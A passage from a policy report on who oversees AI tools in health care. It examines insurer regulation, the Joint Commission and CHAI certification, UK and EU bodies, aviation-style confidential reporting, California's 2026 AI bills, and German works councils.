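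The NAIC's draft gives regulators information but no standard to judge it by. Its questions are optional for states and create no new requirements for an insurer's AI programme. Regulators can let the company decide which uses are important enough to report. The answers are confidential, so doctors and patients can't use them to challenge a denial. The NAIC aimed to adopt a final version at its autumn 2026 meeting.

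*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that insurers' trade groups have heavily criticised the project. A representative of property insurers told regulators that the industry agreed there was no need for a model law and preferred further guidance, according to NAIC minutes (2025). Guidance is easier than a law to change as the technology changes, but it is also easier for insurers to ignore.

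Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave the NAIC working group a useful test of whether oversight is real. An insurer should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. He said a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence of oversight. Insurers most consistently tell him that a human is in the loop, but he has seen little documentation of this. Because clinicians often follow wrong advice from software, a human in the loop offers little assurance without figures to support it.

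Some states may go further. In December 2026 Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a requirement that insurers be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). California is still gathering information, and insurers there have until December 30 to answer a survey on their AI and how they govern it (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*).

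### What doctors ask for and what insurers promise

TechTarget reports that 61% of physicians in a 2025 AMA survey were worried about insurers' growing use of AI in prior authorisation. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy against replacing a physician's review of coverage with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. When an insurer refuses care, the AMA wants it to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind the decision.

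Disclosure would help a doctor write an appeal. The AMA also wants an audit after each significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. These audits would catch problems that a yearly audit could miss for months. But the AMA doesn't say who should do them or how many wrong denials are acceptable. Physicians also have a financial interest, since they earn money from treatment that insurers refuse to cover. Some of that treatment is unnecessary, so a fair audit would need to count wrong approvals as well as wrong denials.

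In June 2025 the insurers' trade association, AHIP, announced that dozens of insurers would answer at least 80% of electronic requests for approval in real time by 2027, provided that doctors sent the necessary documents. The insurers also promised that medical professionals would continue to review every refusal made on clinical grounds. Faster approvals would benefit patients, and AI could help provide them, but insurers could keep both promises without measuring how often their refusals are wrong.

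A regulator could measure how often an insurer wrongly denies care without access to the software's source code. It could draw 300 denials at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and ask independent doctors to decide each case without seeing the software's recommendation or the insurer's decision. If the doctors would have approved 60 of the 300, the share of wrong denials would be about 20%, give or take five percentage points. The insurer could check its approvals the same way, and has a strong incentive to, because it pays for wrong approvals itself.

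## Who sits on the joint bodies that write standards, and who decides?

Professional bodies, unions and insurers mostly write their rules for AI separately. A joint body brings some of them together with hospitals, software makers or regulators to agree on one set of rules. A member's influence depends on who else belongs, who votes, who funds the body, what information members see, and whether the body can stop the use of a system that fails.

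In the US, the Joint Commission, the country's largest health care accreditor, works on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. Britain has set up a national commission to advise its medical device regulator. In the European Union, a standards committee is writing technical rules to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. US aviation offers a model. For decades, airlines have used three-person committees to review confidential safety reports from staff.

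| | Joint Commission and CHAI | UK commission | EU standards committee | Airline review committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a seat | Hospitals, technology companies, insurers, some patient and professional groups | Clinicians, researchers, patient advocates, technology companies | National experts; union and consumer organisations | One person each from the airline, the regulator and the union |
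| Who decides | CHAI's board runs CHAI; the Joint Commission awards the certificate | The regulator, after the commission's advice | National standards bodies, by vote | All three by consensus; the regulator if they can't agree about a violation |
| Who pays | Members, founding health systems, hospitals that apply | Government | Experts' employers; EU grants for unions and consumers | The three parties |
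| What members see | Drafts and discussions | Evidence that people submit | Drafts | The reports themselves |
| Can it stop a system? | No, but it can refuse a certificate | No, but the regulator can | No | No, but the regulator can |

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which evaluates more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes, began a partnership with CHAI in June 2025. It said the partnership would produce AI guidance for over 80% of health care organisations in the United States (Joint Commission, 2025). No college of radiologists or nurses' union reaches nearly as many organisations.

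The guidance followed in September 2025. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers clinical tools, AI scribes, scheduling and even billing software, and has seven elements:

1. AI policies and a governance structure, with regular reports to the hospital's board
2. Patient privacy, and telling patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care
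3. Data security, including limits on what vendors may do with patients' data
4. Continuing quality monitoring
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events to an independent organisation, which can warn others without naming the hospital
6. Assessment of risk and bias, before and after deployment
7. Education and training for staff

Under the guidance, hospitals should regularly test each tool, look at relevant outcomes, build a dashboard and have a way to report errors to their leaders and the vendor. They should check software that informs clinical decisions more often than software that helps with paperwork. The guidance sets no testing interval, sample size or pass mark. It also lets the vendor do a hospital's monitoring, even though the vendor has an interest in the result.

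Under the guidance, the governance structure should include somebody with technology expertise, but everyone else is optional. The team "could include" clinicians, other staff and patients, "as appropriate", so a hospital could follow the guidance with a committee of IT managers and lawyers. The American College of Radiology, by contrast, wants one physician or other trained user in the group. The guidance also doesn't specify who can switch a system off, although overseeing a tool for its whole life presumably includes retiring it.

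CHAI (2025) said that hospitals should interpret the guidance flexibly and promised more practical detail later. That detail came on May 27, 2026, in a set of playbooks that more than 100 health care organisations helped develop. The playbooks cover AI policy, organisational structure, resources, management of AI over its life, risk assessment, data, outside vendors, and training and feedback.

The playbook on structure comes closer to addressing who can stop a system. Slides from CHCANYS, New York State's association of community health centres, summarise its first steps as appointing a lead, forming a committee from several departments, setting up a process for proposing new AI, and defining "escalation and override paths". A nurse in a hospital that took these steps would know whom to call about a bad alert, but the hospital would still decide whether that person could suspend the system.

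### A certificate for the hospital, not the software

The Joint Commission launched its voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June 2026. The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Organisations can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

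The certificate applies to an organisation's processes and doesn't validate any AI product, so a certified hospital could still have an alert that misses half of sepsis cases. Assessors may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for dealing with bias, and staff training, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

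Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey group with 18 hospitals, became the first holder in July 2026. It appears to be the only holder announced by early December, although CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Healthcare Dive (2026) that many of the coalition's health systems were preparing to apply. The fee depends on the organisation's type and size. Hackensack Meridian's assessment took three weeks, but the group had already been using its own AI governance framework for four years.

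The assessment covers how a hospital evaluates and uses its AI tools, as well as its policies. Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital officer, described it in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked a tool from the inventory and asked for the vendor contract, the data used to evaluate the tool, and the records of how the hospital had rated its risks and introduced it. The assessor then asked its users whether it helped them, whether they followed it slavishly, and whether they knew it existed. An emergency nurse said staff treated its output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

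This is a better check than the radiologists' ARCH-AI badge, which relies on a site's own statements. It also gives nurses a chance to contradict a manager's account. The more tools the assessor traces, the more likely the check is to find a problem. If a hospital monitors 10 of its 100 AI tools badly, tracing one at random has a 10% chance of picking a badly monitored tool, and tracing five has about a 42% chance of picking at least one.

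Interviewing nurses does not give them a vote. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) lists staff training among the areas assessed, but lists no requirement for nurses to help choose, test or withdraw software. Many clinicians have little involvement in such decisions, and in a Wolters Kluwer report cited by Healthcare Dive, only 27% said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance.

CHAI also planned to test products. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of laboratories to check AI before hospitals bought it. The plan collapsed in early 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson now calls the plan a misstep and says clinicians were more interested in monitoring after deployment. He recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful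 of models.

His story is a good reason to help hospitals with monitoring, but also to share the testing. If a rich hospital can barely afford to check a few models, a small one can't check dozens, however good its policies are.

### Who has power in the coalition

CHAI has nearly 3,000 member organisations. According to CHAI's *Who we are*, 75% of them are "industry", and about a quarter of those are startups. Technology companies probably make up less than 75% of members, because the founding partners also include health care companies such as CVS and UnitedHealth. CHAI has 218 health systems, about 7% of its members, so industry outnumbers them by roughly ten to one. Professional, philanthropic and standards organisations together number just over 100.

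Who sits on a joint body's board matters more than how many members the body has. The board that CHAI (2024) announced had seven voting members. Four came from Mayo Clinic, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford, and one of them had also founded a company that sells a sepsis alert. The other three came from Microsoft, a venture capital firm and the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit. None represented a union or a nursing organisation. In 2025 the head of the national association of community health centres joined the board, according to CHAI's *Coalition for Health AI Announces New Board Member* (2025). Microsoft's member later stepped down.

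The coalition also set up an advisory board for patients and communities, but one of its two chairs was Google and YouTube's head of health care. The other was the chief executive of the Digital Medicine Society, who already sat on the main board. CHAI did arrange for the National Health Council, which speaks for people with chronic diseases and disabilities, to encourage its member groups to join the working groups. In 2025, CHAI started an education programme for nurses with Florida State University, which may help them contribute but doesn't give them a say in what the coalition recommends.

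Some of the work needs people from industry. Two people led the first working group, on how to test generative AI. One was the chief technology officer of Abridge, which sells an AI scribe. He knew the technology well but also had an interest in tests that his product would pass. The other, Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, was senior author of the Michigan study that found Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly. Pairing them was sensible, but the leadership would have been better with a third person who had to read and correct AI-written notes on a ward.

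Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, one of them told the publication. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much CHAI gains when those companies sell more.

### What the critics got right

In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, attacked the coalition in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They compared its role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety and accused the Biden administration of giving large technology companies the power to stifle startups. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned of a "regulatory cartel".

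Anderson replied that CHAI "has no regulatory mission or role" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*). He added that about 700 members were startups, outnumbering the big technology companies, and that each company got only one seat in a working group (Gizmodo, *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). But the founding partners, which then included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that helped shape governance decisions. Amazon and Microsoft left after the federal criticism.

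Anderson is right that CHAI has never had legal power over anyone. Two federal officials sat on its board without a vote, and both had resigned by July 2024. O'Neill's concern that startups feel obliged to join is more plausible, because companies want to sell to CHAI's member hospitals. If the Joint Commission made the certificate a condition of accreditation, hospitals would find it very hard to refuse a standard that CHAI's members had helped to write.

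O'Neill and Makary objected on behalf of startups, though, and giving startups more seats would not help nurses or patients. They also didn't name another body to write the standards.

Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, raised a concern more directly related to safety. She told Trang (2025), in *Coalition for Health AI will help Joint Commission write responsible AI ‘playbooks’*, that nobody yet knows exactly how to regulate AI in medicine, and that accreditation fees would become the business model for CHAI, the Joint Commission and the American College of Radiology. She feared that hospitals would hide their AI's imperfections from inspectors. An assessor could counter this by asking each hospital for an example of a tool it had changed or withdrawn, a test that Edin Imsirovic of AM Best suggested for insurers.

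### Britain's advisory commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, launched the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist who researches the regulation of medical AI, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The MHRA brought in clinicians, researchers, patient advocates and companies such as Google and Microsoft.

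From December 2025 to February 2026, the commission invited evidence from anyone, including patients and NHS staff. It asked whether the existing rules were adequate, how to find problems once AI is in use, and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health care organisations and individual clinicians. The last question matters a great deal to doctors and nurses, who could otherwise take the blame for software they didn't choose.

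The commission's job is to recommend a new regulatory framework, but the MHRA decides what to adopt, and some changes would need ministers or Parliament. Its members are in much the same position as the California nurses who can recommend against an AI product but can't block it. People who only sent in evidence have even less influence. In Sherry Arnstein's terms this is consultation, and it is more than a token only if the MHRA explains what it did with the evidence.

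Hughes's post is worth copying. Her office exists to promote patients' interests, so she doesn't depend on a technology company or a hospital for her seat. CHAI's patient advisory board would have been more convincing if someone like her had chaired it.

### Unions and consumers in European standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then formally cited. As passed in 2024, the Act classed most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk. The people who write the standards therefore help decide what counts as enough testing or human oversight.

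JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, does most of the work. National standards bodies send experts to it and vote on the drafts. A 2012 EU regulation also gives a recognised place to organisations that represent workers, consumers, small businesses and the environment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers and ANEC consumers.

Both can send experts to meetings, read drafts, propose wording and submit formal opinions, but neither can vote. This is still more than American nurses get from CHAI, because the ETUC's place doesn't depend on an invitation. EU grants help pay for the work. Without them, few unions could afford to have someone read hundreds of pages of drafts on data quality and risk management.

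Companies can afford many more experts. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. About 55% worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% for civil society. This imbalance would matter even if unions had a vote, because people with time to write a draft influence it more than those who comment at the end.

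The ETUC and ANEC also want some matters kept out of standards. ANEC objects to using standards to define fundamental rights, and the ETUC doesn't want them to replace collective bargaining over working conditions. Their objection is strong where a standard would settle a value judgement, such as how many missed cases are acceptable, and weaker where it would set something like the format of an error log.

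In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish the delayed drafts of the AI standards, and to publish a standard without a final vote if it had passed an earlier vote. This should speed up the standards, but it leaves less time for organisations that can only comment to persuade those that vote.

### How airlines review confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but airlines had no routine way to warn one another.

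Hospitals that use the same AI product are in a similar position. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 might harm two a year at one hospital and look like bad luck. Across 100 hospitals of that size, it would harm 200 a year.

NASA has run a national system for confidential aviation reports since 1976. Aviation Safety Action Programs, which American Airlines pioneered in 1994, go further by giving each airline a committee to investigate reports and agree on a response. The airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and usually the employees' union sign an agreement, and each appoints one member. Under FAA guidance, a pilots' programme works like this:

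1. A pilot reports a mistake or hazard, normally within 24 hours of the end of that day's flying.
2. The committee decides whether to accept the report. It excludes crime, drug or alcohol misuse, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.
3. If it accepts the report, the FAA doesn't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, even if the pilot broke a rule.
4. The committee looks for the cause and agrees on a remedy, such as training for the pilot or a change in the airline's procedures.
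5. A pilot who refuses the agreed training can lose the protection.

Consensus means all three members can support a decision, even if it wasn't their first choice. If they can't agree on how to handle an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides, so the union can't veto enforcement. But the union sees the evidence and takes part in every decision, unlike a nurse who files an incident report and never hears what happened.

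Pilots have several reasons to trust the system. The FAA has promised in writing not to punish pilots over accepted reports, and the airline usually agrees not to use them for discipline. Federal rules protect the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and since 2018 reports have been legally presumed to qualify unless the committee finds otherwise. The union's member on the committee can also object if the airline tries to break that agreement.

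That trust can fail. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 when the airline and the union couldn't agree on protection from discipline, and they took more than a year to restore it.

The best-supported benefit is that the FAA and airlines learn about mistakes only the crew knew of. It is much harder to show that the programmes prevent crashes. A partnership of government and industry estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but airlines also introduced better cockpit warnings and training in those years. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was missing much of the benefit because it did too little to analyse reports across airlines and hadn't clarified which events qualified.

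### What hospitals would need

American hospitals already have part of this model. The fifth element of the Joint Commission's guidance is confidential reporting, and ECRI now accepts reports of AI errors from providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A 2005 federal law keeps many reports to patient-safety organisations such as ECRI out of court and bars employers from punishing staff for making them in good faith.

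Hospitals have no regulator that can make the FAA's promise. The FAA both licenses pilots and oversees airlines. In US health care, the Food and Drug Administration regulates some of the software, state boards license nurses, hospitals discipline them, and patients can sue. The 2005 law protects a nurse from punishment for reporting a mistake, but not necessarily for the mistake itself. If she followed a bad recommendation and a patient was hurt, none of these bodies can promise her that the others will take no action against her.

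Hospitals also often lack the evidence to investigate an alert. A committee would need to know which version of the software was running, what data it had received and what score it had produced, and the vendor may hold that information. Aviation investigators, by contrast, can compare a pilot's report with recorded flight data. Nurses also seldom know to report an alert that never sounded, whereas pilots usually realise when they have flown at the wrong altitude.

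Most US nurses and doctors have no union to appoint the third member. Elected staff representatives could fill the seat, but they would have less protection if they opposed management.

A hospital could still try a small version for one alert system without waiting for a new law. Management, the software maker and the nurses who use the alerts would each appoint a member. The hospital would promise not to discipline anyone over an honest mistake reported within 24 hours, and the maker would have to supply the logs. If the three members couldn't agree on whether an alert was safe, the hospital's patient-safety officer would decide, and could switch it off in the meantime.

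## What rights does the law give professions and workers?

A hospital can set up a joint committee on its alerts and then ignore the committee's advice. A law can require every hospital to involve its staff, but how much staff gain depends on which rights the law gives them. A right to be informed lets a nurse see how a sepsis alert performed in tests. A right to be consulted lets her object before the hospital buys the alert, though the hospital can still buy it. A right to override protects her job if she goes against the alert's advice for one patient. Staff can keep the alert off the wards only if they have a right to approve or block it.

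California's legislature passed four bills on AI in health care in 2026. On September 30 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them, AB 1979 and SB 503, and vetoed AB 2575 and SB 903. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that union leaders had told Newsom a package of eight AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. The EU's AI Act and Germany's law on works councils give employees some rights that none of the California bills offered.

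| Law | Informed? | Consulted? | Protected when overriding? | Able to block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 (signed) | No | No | Partly | No |
| SB 503 (signed) | The hospital is, but not its staff | No | No | No |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | No, after amendments | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, about high-risk systems used on them at work | Not by the Act itself | Partly | No |
| German works council law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for technology that can monitor staff |

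SB 903 is not in the table because it dealt mainly with what AI may do in mental health care.

### What California signed

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still use independent judgement when software informs their care. It bars these providers from using AI to perform clinical work that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it. A hospital couldn't, for example, use software to direct an unlicensed aide to give a drug.

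The bill got weaker as it moved through the legislature. An early draft banned AI from any activity that requires a clinician's professional judgement. A later one required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on software. The California Hospital Association objected that nobody could enforce a duty to "ensure" this, because it made the hospital answerable for judgements that clinicians make. After the wording changed to "reasonable steps", the association became neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

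The hospitals' objection was reasonable, since no employer can guarantee that a tired doctor will use her own judgement. But a hospital controls whether managers count overrides against nurses and whether nurses have time to check an alert before acting on it. AB 1979 could have listed steps to address these issues, but it doesn't. According to National Nurses United's press release *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the bill ensures that employers cannot use AI to replace clinical judgement, but the bill's text guarantees less than that.

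The law's larger weakness is enforcement. The medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and a licensing board can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Earlier drafts would have placed the rules in hospital licensing law, where a violation could be a crime. Most of the duties fall on hospitals, but the final version names no agency to act against a hospital that pressures its nurses to follow an alert.

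SB 503 deals with bias. Developers and health care organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support systems that may harm patients because of characteristics such as race or sex, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Developers must give the hospital a summary of the training data, an account of how they evaluated the system, and advice on monitoring it. In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law firm Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this requirement because developers are generally unwilling to share such documents.

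The documents go to the hospital, but SB 503 gives the nurses and doctors there no right to read them. A union could still request them under federal bargaining law if it can show why they matter to working conditions.

SB 503 also lost most of its checks on the way. The versions published by CalMatters (2026) include, at different stages:

- a state advisory board that would develop a standard test for bias
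- a bias test at least every three years
- a yearly outside audit from 2030, with a public summary
- yearly reports from hospitals to the state, which would publish them

The signed law has none of these. It requires hospitals to "regularly monitor" the systems they have identified as risky, but it sets no schedule and names no enforcer.

The author of SB 503, Akilah Weber Pierson, a senator and physician, cited the best-known case of bias in health care software, an algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs by predicting their costs (Weber Pierson, in *SB 503*). At that point the bill covered software for allocating health care resources as well as for clinical decisions. The final law covers only software that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it might not cover an algorithm that picks patients for extra help.

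ATA Action (2026), a lobby group for telehealth companies, asked Newsom to veto SB 503. It complained that the bill defines a "biased impact" as harm to an individual, while other California laws compare groups. This criticism of the drafting is fair, because nobody can tell from one missed case of sepsis whether the patient's race played a part. In practice a hospital would have to compare groups anyway. The harder problem is that SB 503 doesn't specify which fairness measure to use. These measures can conflict, so a hospital could report whichever one made its software look best.

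### Why two bills failed

AB 2575, a bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions, came closest to giving nurses an enforceable right to override AI, but it was vetoed. The vetoed version had two main parts, according to the text from CalMatters (2026).

An employer could not have punished someone providing direct patient care "based solely on" overriding or relying on a decision-support system. A nurse could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue. She would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow the hospital's written procedures, except for any procedure that barred her from ever overriding the software.

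The other part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits. Suppose a sepsis alert wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the nurse accepts the rating and the patient dies. The software maker could argue that the nurse's failure to override the rating was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the maker's liability. The bill would have barred that argument, but the maker could still have asked a jury to assign part of the blame to someone else.

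Earlier drafts also gave staff a right to information. The April version required hospitals to tell everyone who used such a system how it worked, and that they could override it if they judged it necessary. A later version let staff ask for a list of every system in use, with a summary of how each had been validated and how it performed. The bill passed without either requirement. The late-August version, in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), added only the section on lawsuits and the one on workers' rights.

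Cost may help explain the cuts. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) reports that the University of California estimated the April version would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly for tracking the systems and extracting data from vendors. The university employs the nurses who would have gained these rights, so it had a reason to estimate high. But if the figure is roughly right, it suggests that the university didn't have much of this information about software it was using on patients. SB 503 should now make some of that information cheaper to get.

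Hospitals, Kaiser Permanente, medical device companies and health insurers opposed the April version, as did the California Medical Association and the state's societies of radiologists and pathologists. They said it was too broad because it would have covered basic medication alerts that hospitals had used safely for years. Doctors' organisations thus lobbied against a bill meant to protect clinicians' judgement, which shows that the professions cannot be assumed to share one interest.

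Newsom objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The message didn't cover the part of the bill on lawsuits.

The bill tried to avoid this problem by stating that the Commissioner need not decide whether a nurse had met the standard of care, and that the Commissioner's findings would not settle a malpractice or licensing case. But an employer would nearly always say that it had disciplined the nurse for poor care, not for the override. The Commissioner would then have had to judge whether that explanation was honest, which is difficult without forming some view of the care. In April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers,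 had heard a related concern that the bill might shield staff from professional accountability. The legislature could answer both objections by letting the Commissioner get an opinion from the nursing board.

The word "solely" was a weakness from the nurses' point of view. A manager who disliked a nurse's overrides could also have cited late charting, and the nurse would have had to show that this was a pretext.

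SB 903 dealt with mental health care. Its sponsors were the state's associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill would have restricted AI psychotherapy, banned companies from advertising companion chatbots as psychotherapy and let licensing boards enforce the rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) described concern about "AI therapists" working without clinical oversight and chatbots whose advice had ended in tragedy.

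SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the score. Bihorac reports that Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad, including the need for direct approval of routine screening results, and invited more work on the subject. He may have been right about screening. If a clinic screens 1,000 people a month and a therapist spends three minutes approving each result, the approvals take 50 hours that could have gone to patients.

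The bill had passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Both votes far exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor since about 1980.

### What a nurse in California can still rely on

Suppose a nurse overrides an alert in 2027 and her manager gives her a warning for it. AB 1979 supports her argument that the hospital should have left her free to decide, but it doesn't give her an agency to complain to. If she has a union contract like the University of California's, she can file a grievance.

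A law that Newsom signed the same day bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It could help a nurse whom software marks down automatically, but it wouldn't help if her manager read a report of her overrides and decided to discipline her.

An older state law prohibits hospitals from punishing staff who complain about the quality of care. A nurse who distrusts an alert is therefore better protected if she reports it in writing as well as overriding it. Reporting is also better for patients, because it can lead the hospital to fix the alert for everyone.

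California bars defendants in lawsuits from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that a clinician should have overridden it.

The right to information about AI tools is the least secure of these rights. Since January 2025 a federal rule has required makers of certified health record software to let users see details of the predictive tools they supply, including how those tools were tested. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing that requirement.

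### Licensing boards judge the clinician

AB 1979 relies on licensing boards, which have much power over clinicians but very little over software. The Medical Board of California judges doctors by the standard of care and can suspend or revoke their licences. Its *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979 explains that doctors may use AI as a tool, but only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state.

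Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because a sepsis alert gave a low score, and the patient dies. The medical board can examine the patient's record and ask whether a careful doctor would have relied on the score. That depends partly on how often the alert misses sepsis. If it misses two-thirds of cases, as the first Epic model did in Michigan, the low score was weak evidence that the patient didn't have sepsis. But the board doesn't test software, and the doctor may never have seen the alert's miss rate. Provisions cut from AB 2575 would have let her ask for it.

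The Federation of State Medical Boards adopted recommendations on AI in 2024. It holds doctors responsible for how they respond to AI, and treats failing to apply human judgement to its output as a breach of professional duty. It also recommends that doctors record why they depart from AI's advice. These records help when something goes wrong, but if only departures need a written explanation, following the software becomes the easier choice on a busy shift.

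Nurses face a similar conflict. California's nursing regulations require registered nurses to act as the patient's advocate, including by trying to change decisions that are against the patient's interests. In principle, a nurse's board could discipline her for following an incorrect AI alert, and her employer could discipline her for ignoring a correct one.

Several states have changed their licensing rules since 2025:

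- Texas has required clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it.
- Oregon has barred AI from using titles such as "registered nurse".
- California has barred AI products from implying that they have a health care licence, and lets licensing boards act against the companies that make or use them.
- Utah has gone the other way, with a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

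California's rule on titles and the court orders available under AB 1979 both let a board act against a company, but neither lets it check whether a system works. The Medical Board expected AB 1979's ordinary costs to be minor, but warned of major litigation costs if it sought an injunction. A board with a limited budget will probably keep focusing mostly on individual doctors.

AB 1979's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, cited the experiment in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. The experiment supports testing the software more than it supports AB 1979, because the clinicians were already free to disagree with the model.

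### What Europe's AI Act requires employers to tell workers

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system on them at work. The Act's high-risk list includes software that evaluates employees, monitors their performance or assigns tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A system that graded nurses' telephone manner would probably count.

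Nurses use a sepsis alert, but the hospital applies it to patients. Many such alerts are medical devices, which can make them high-risk. Even so, a hospital could argue that its nurses are not "subject to" the alert, so it need not inform them. The argument would be weaker if the alert also recorded how quickly each nurse responded.

Other duties in the Act matter more for patients. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

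1. follow the maker's instructions
2. assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
3. monitor how the system works
4. stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities if it has reason to think the system is dangerous

The word "authority" is useful to clinicians. If a hospital names a senior nurse as the overseer but lets only the IT department suspend the alert, the nurse could argue that the hospital has broken the law. National authorities can fine organisations that ignore these duties, which is more than AB 1979 provides for. But the hospital chooses the overseer, and the Act gives staff no vote.

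Amendments in 2026 delayed these duties. For the listed uses, such as managing workers, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. European nurses will therefore wait longer for their new law than nurses in California.

The AI Act doesn't require employers to consult workers, but it leaves countries free to give workers more rights. An older EU directive requires larger employers to consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially.

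### Works councils in Germany

German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone in the workplace whether or not they belong to a union. The council has several rights relevant to AI.

The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss with it the effects on employees. The council can call in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, so the employer can't argue that one is unnecessary. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee.

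The strongest right requires employers to get the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The committee can therefore overrule the council, but a court can stop an employer who goes ahead without an agreement.

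German courts look at whether a system can be used to monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. An alert system that logs which nurse dismissed an alert and when would probably meet that test. The works council could then insist that managers not use the log for discipline, which comes close to the protection AB 2575 would have given.

The same right could hinder safety checks. An agreement that banned any analysis of individual workers would hide that one nurse dismisses far more alerts than her colleagues. A better agreement would allow a small patient-safety team, but not her line manager, to see the names.

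An AI tool that records nothing about its users can fall outside this right. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A hospital tool that kept no record of who asked for advice could fall outside the right for the same reason, even if the advice was dangerous.

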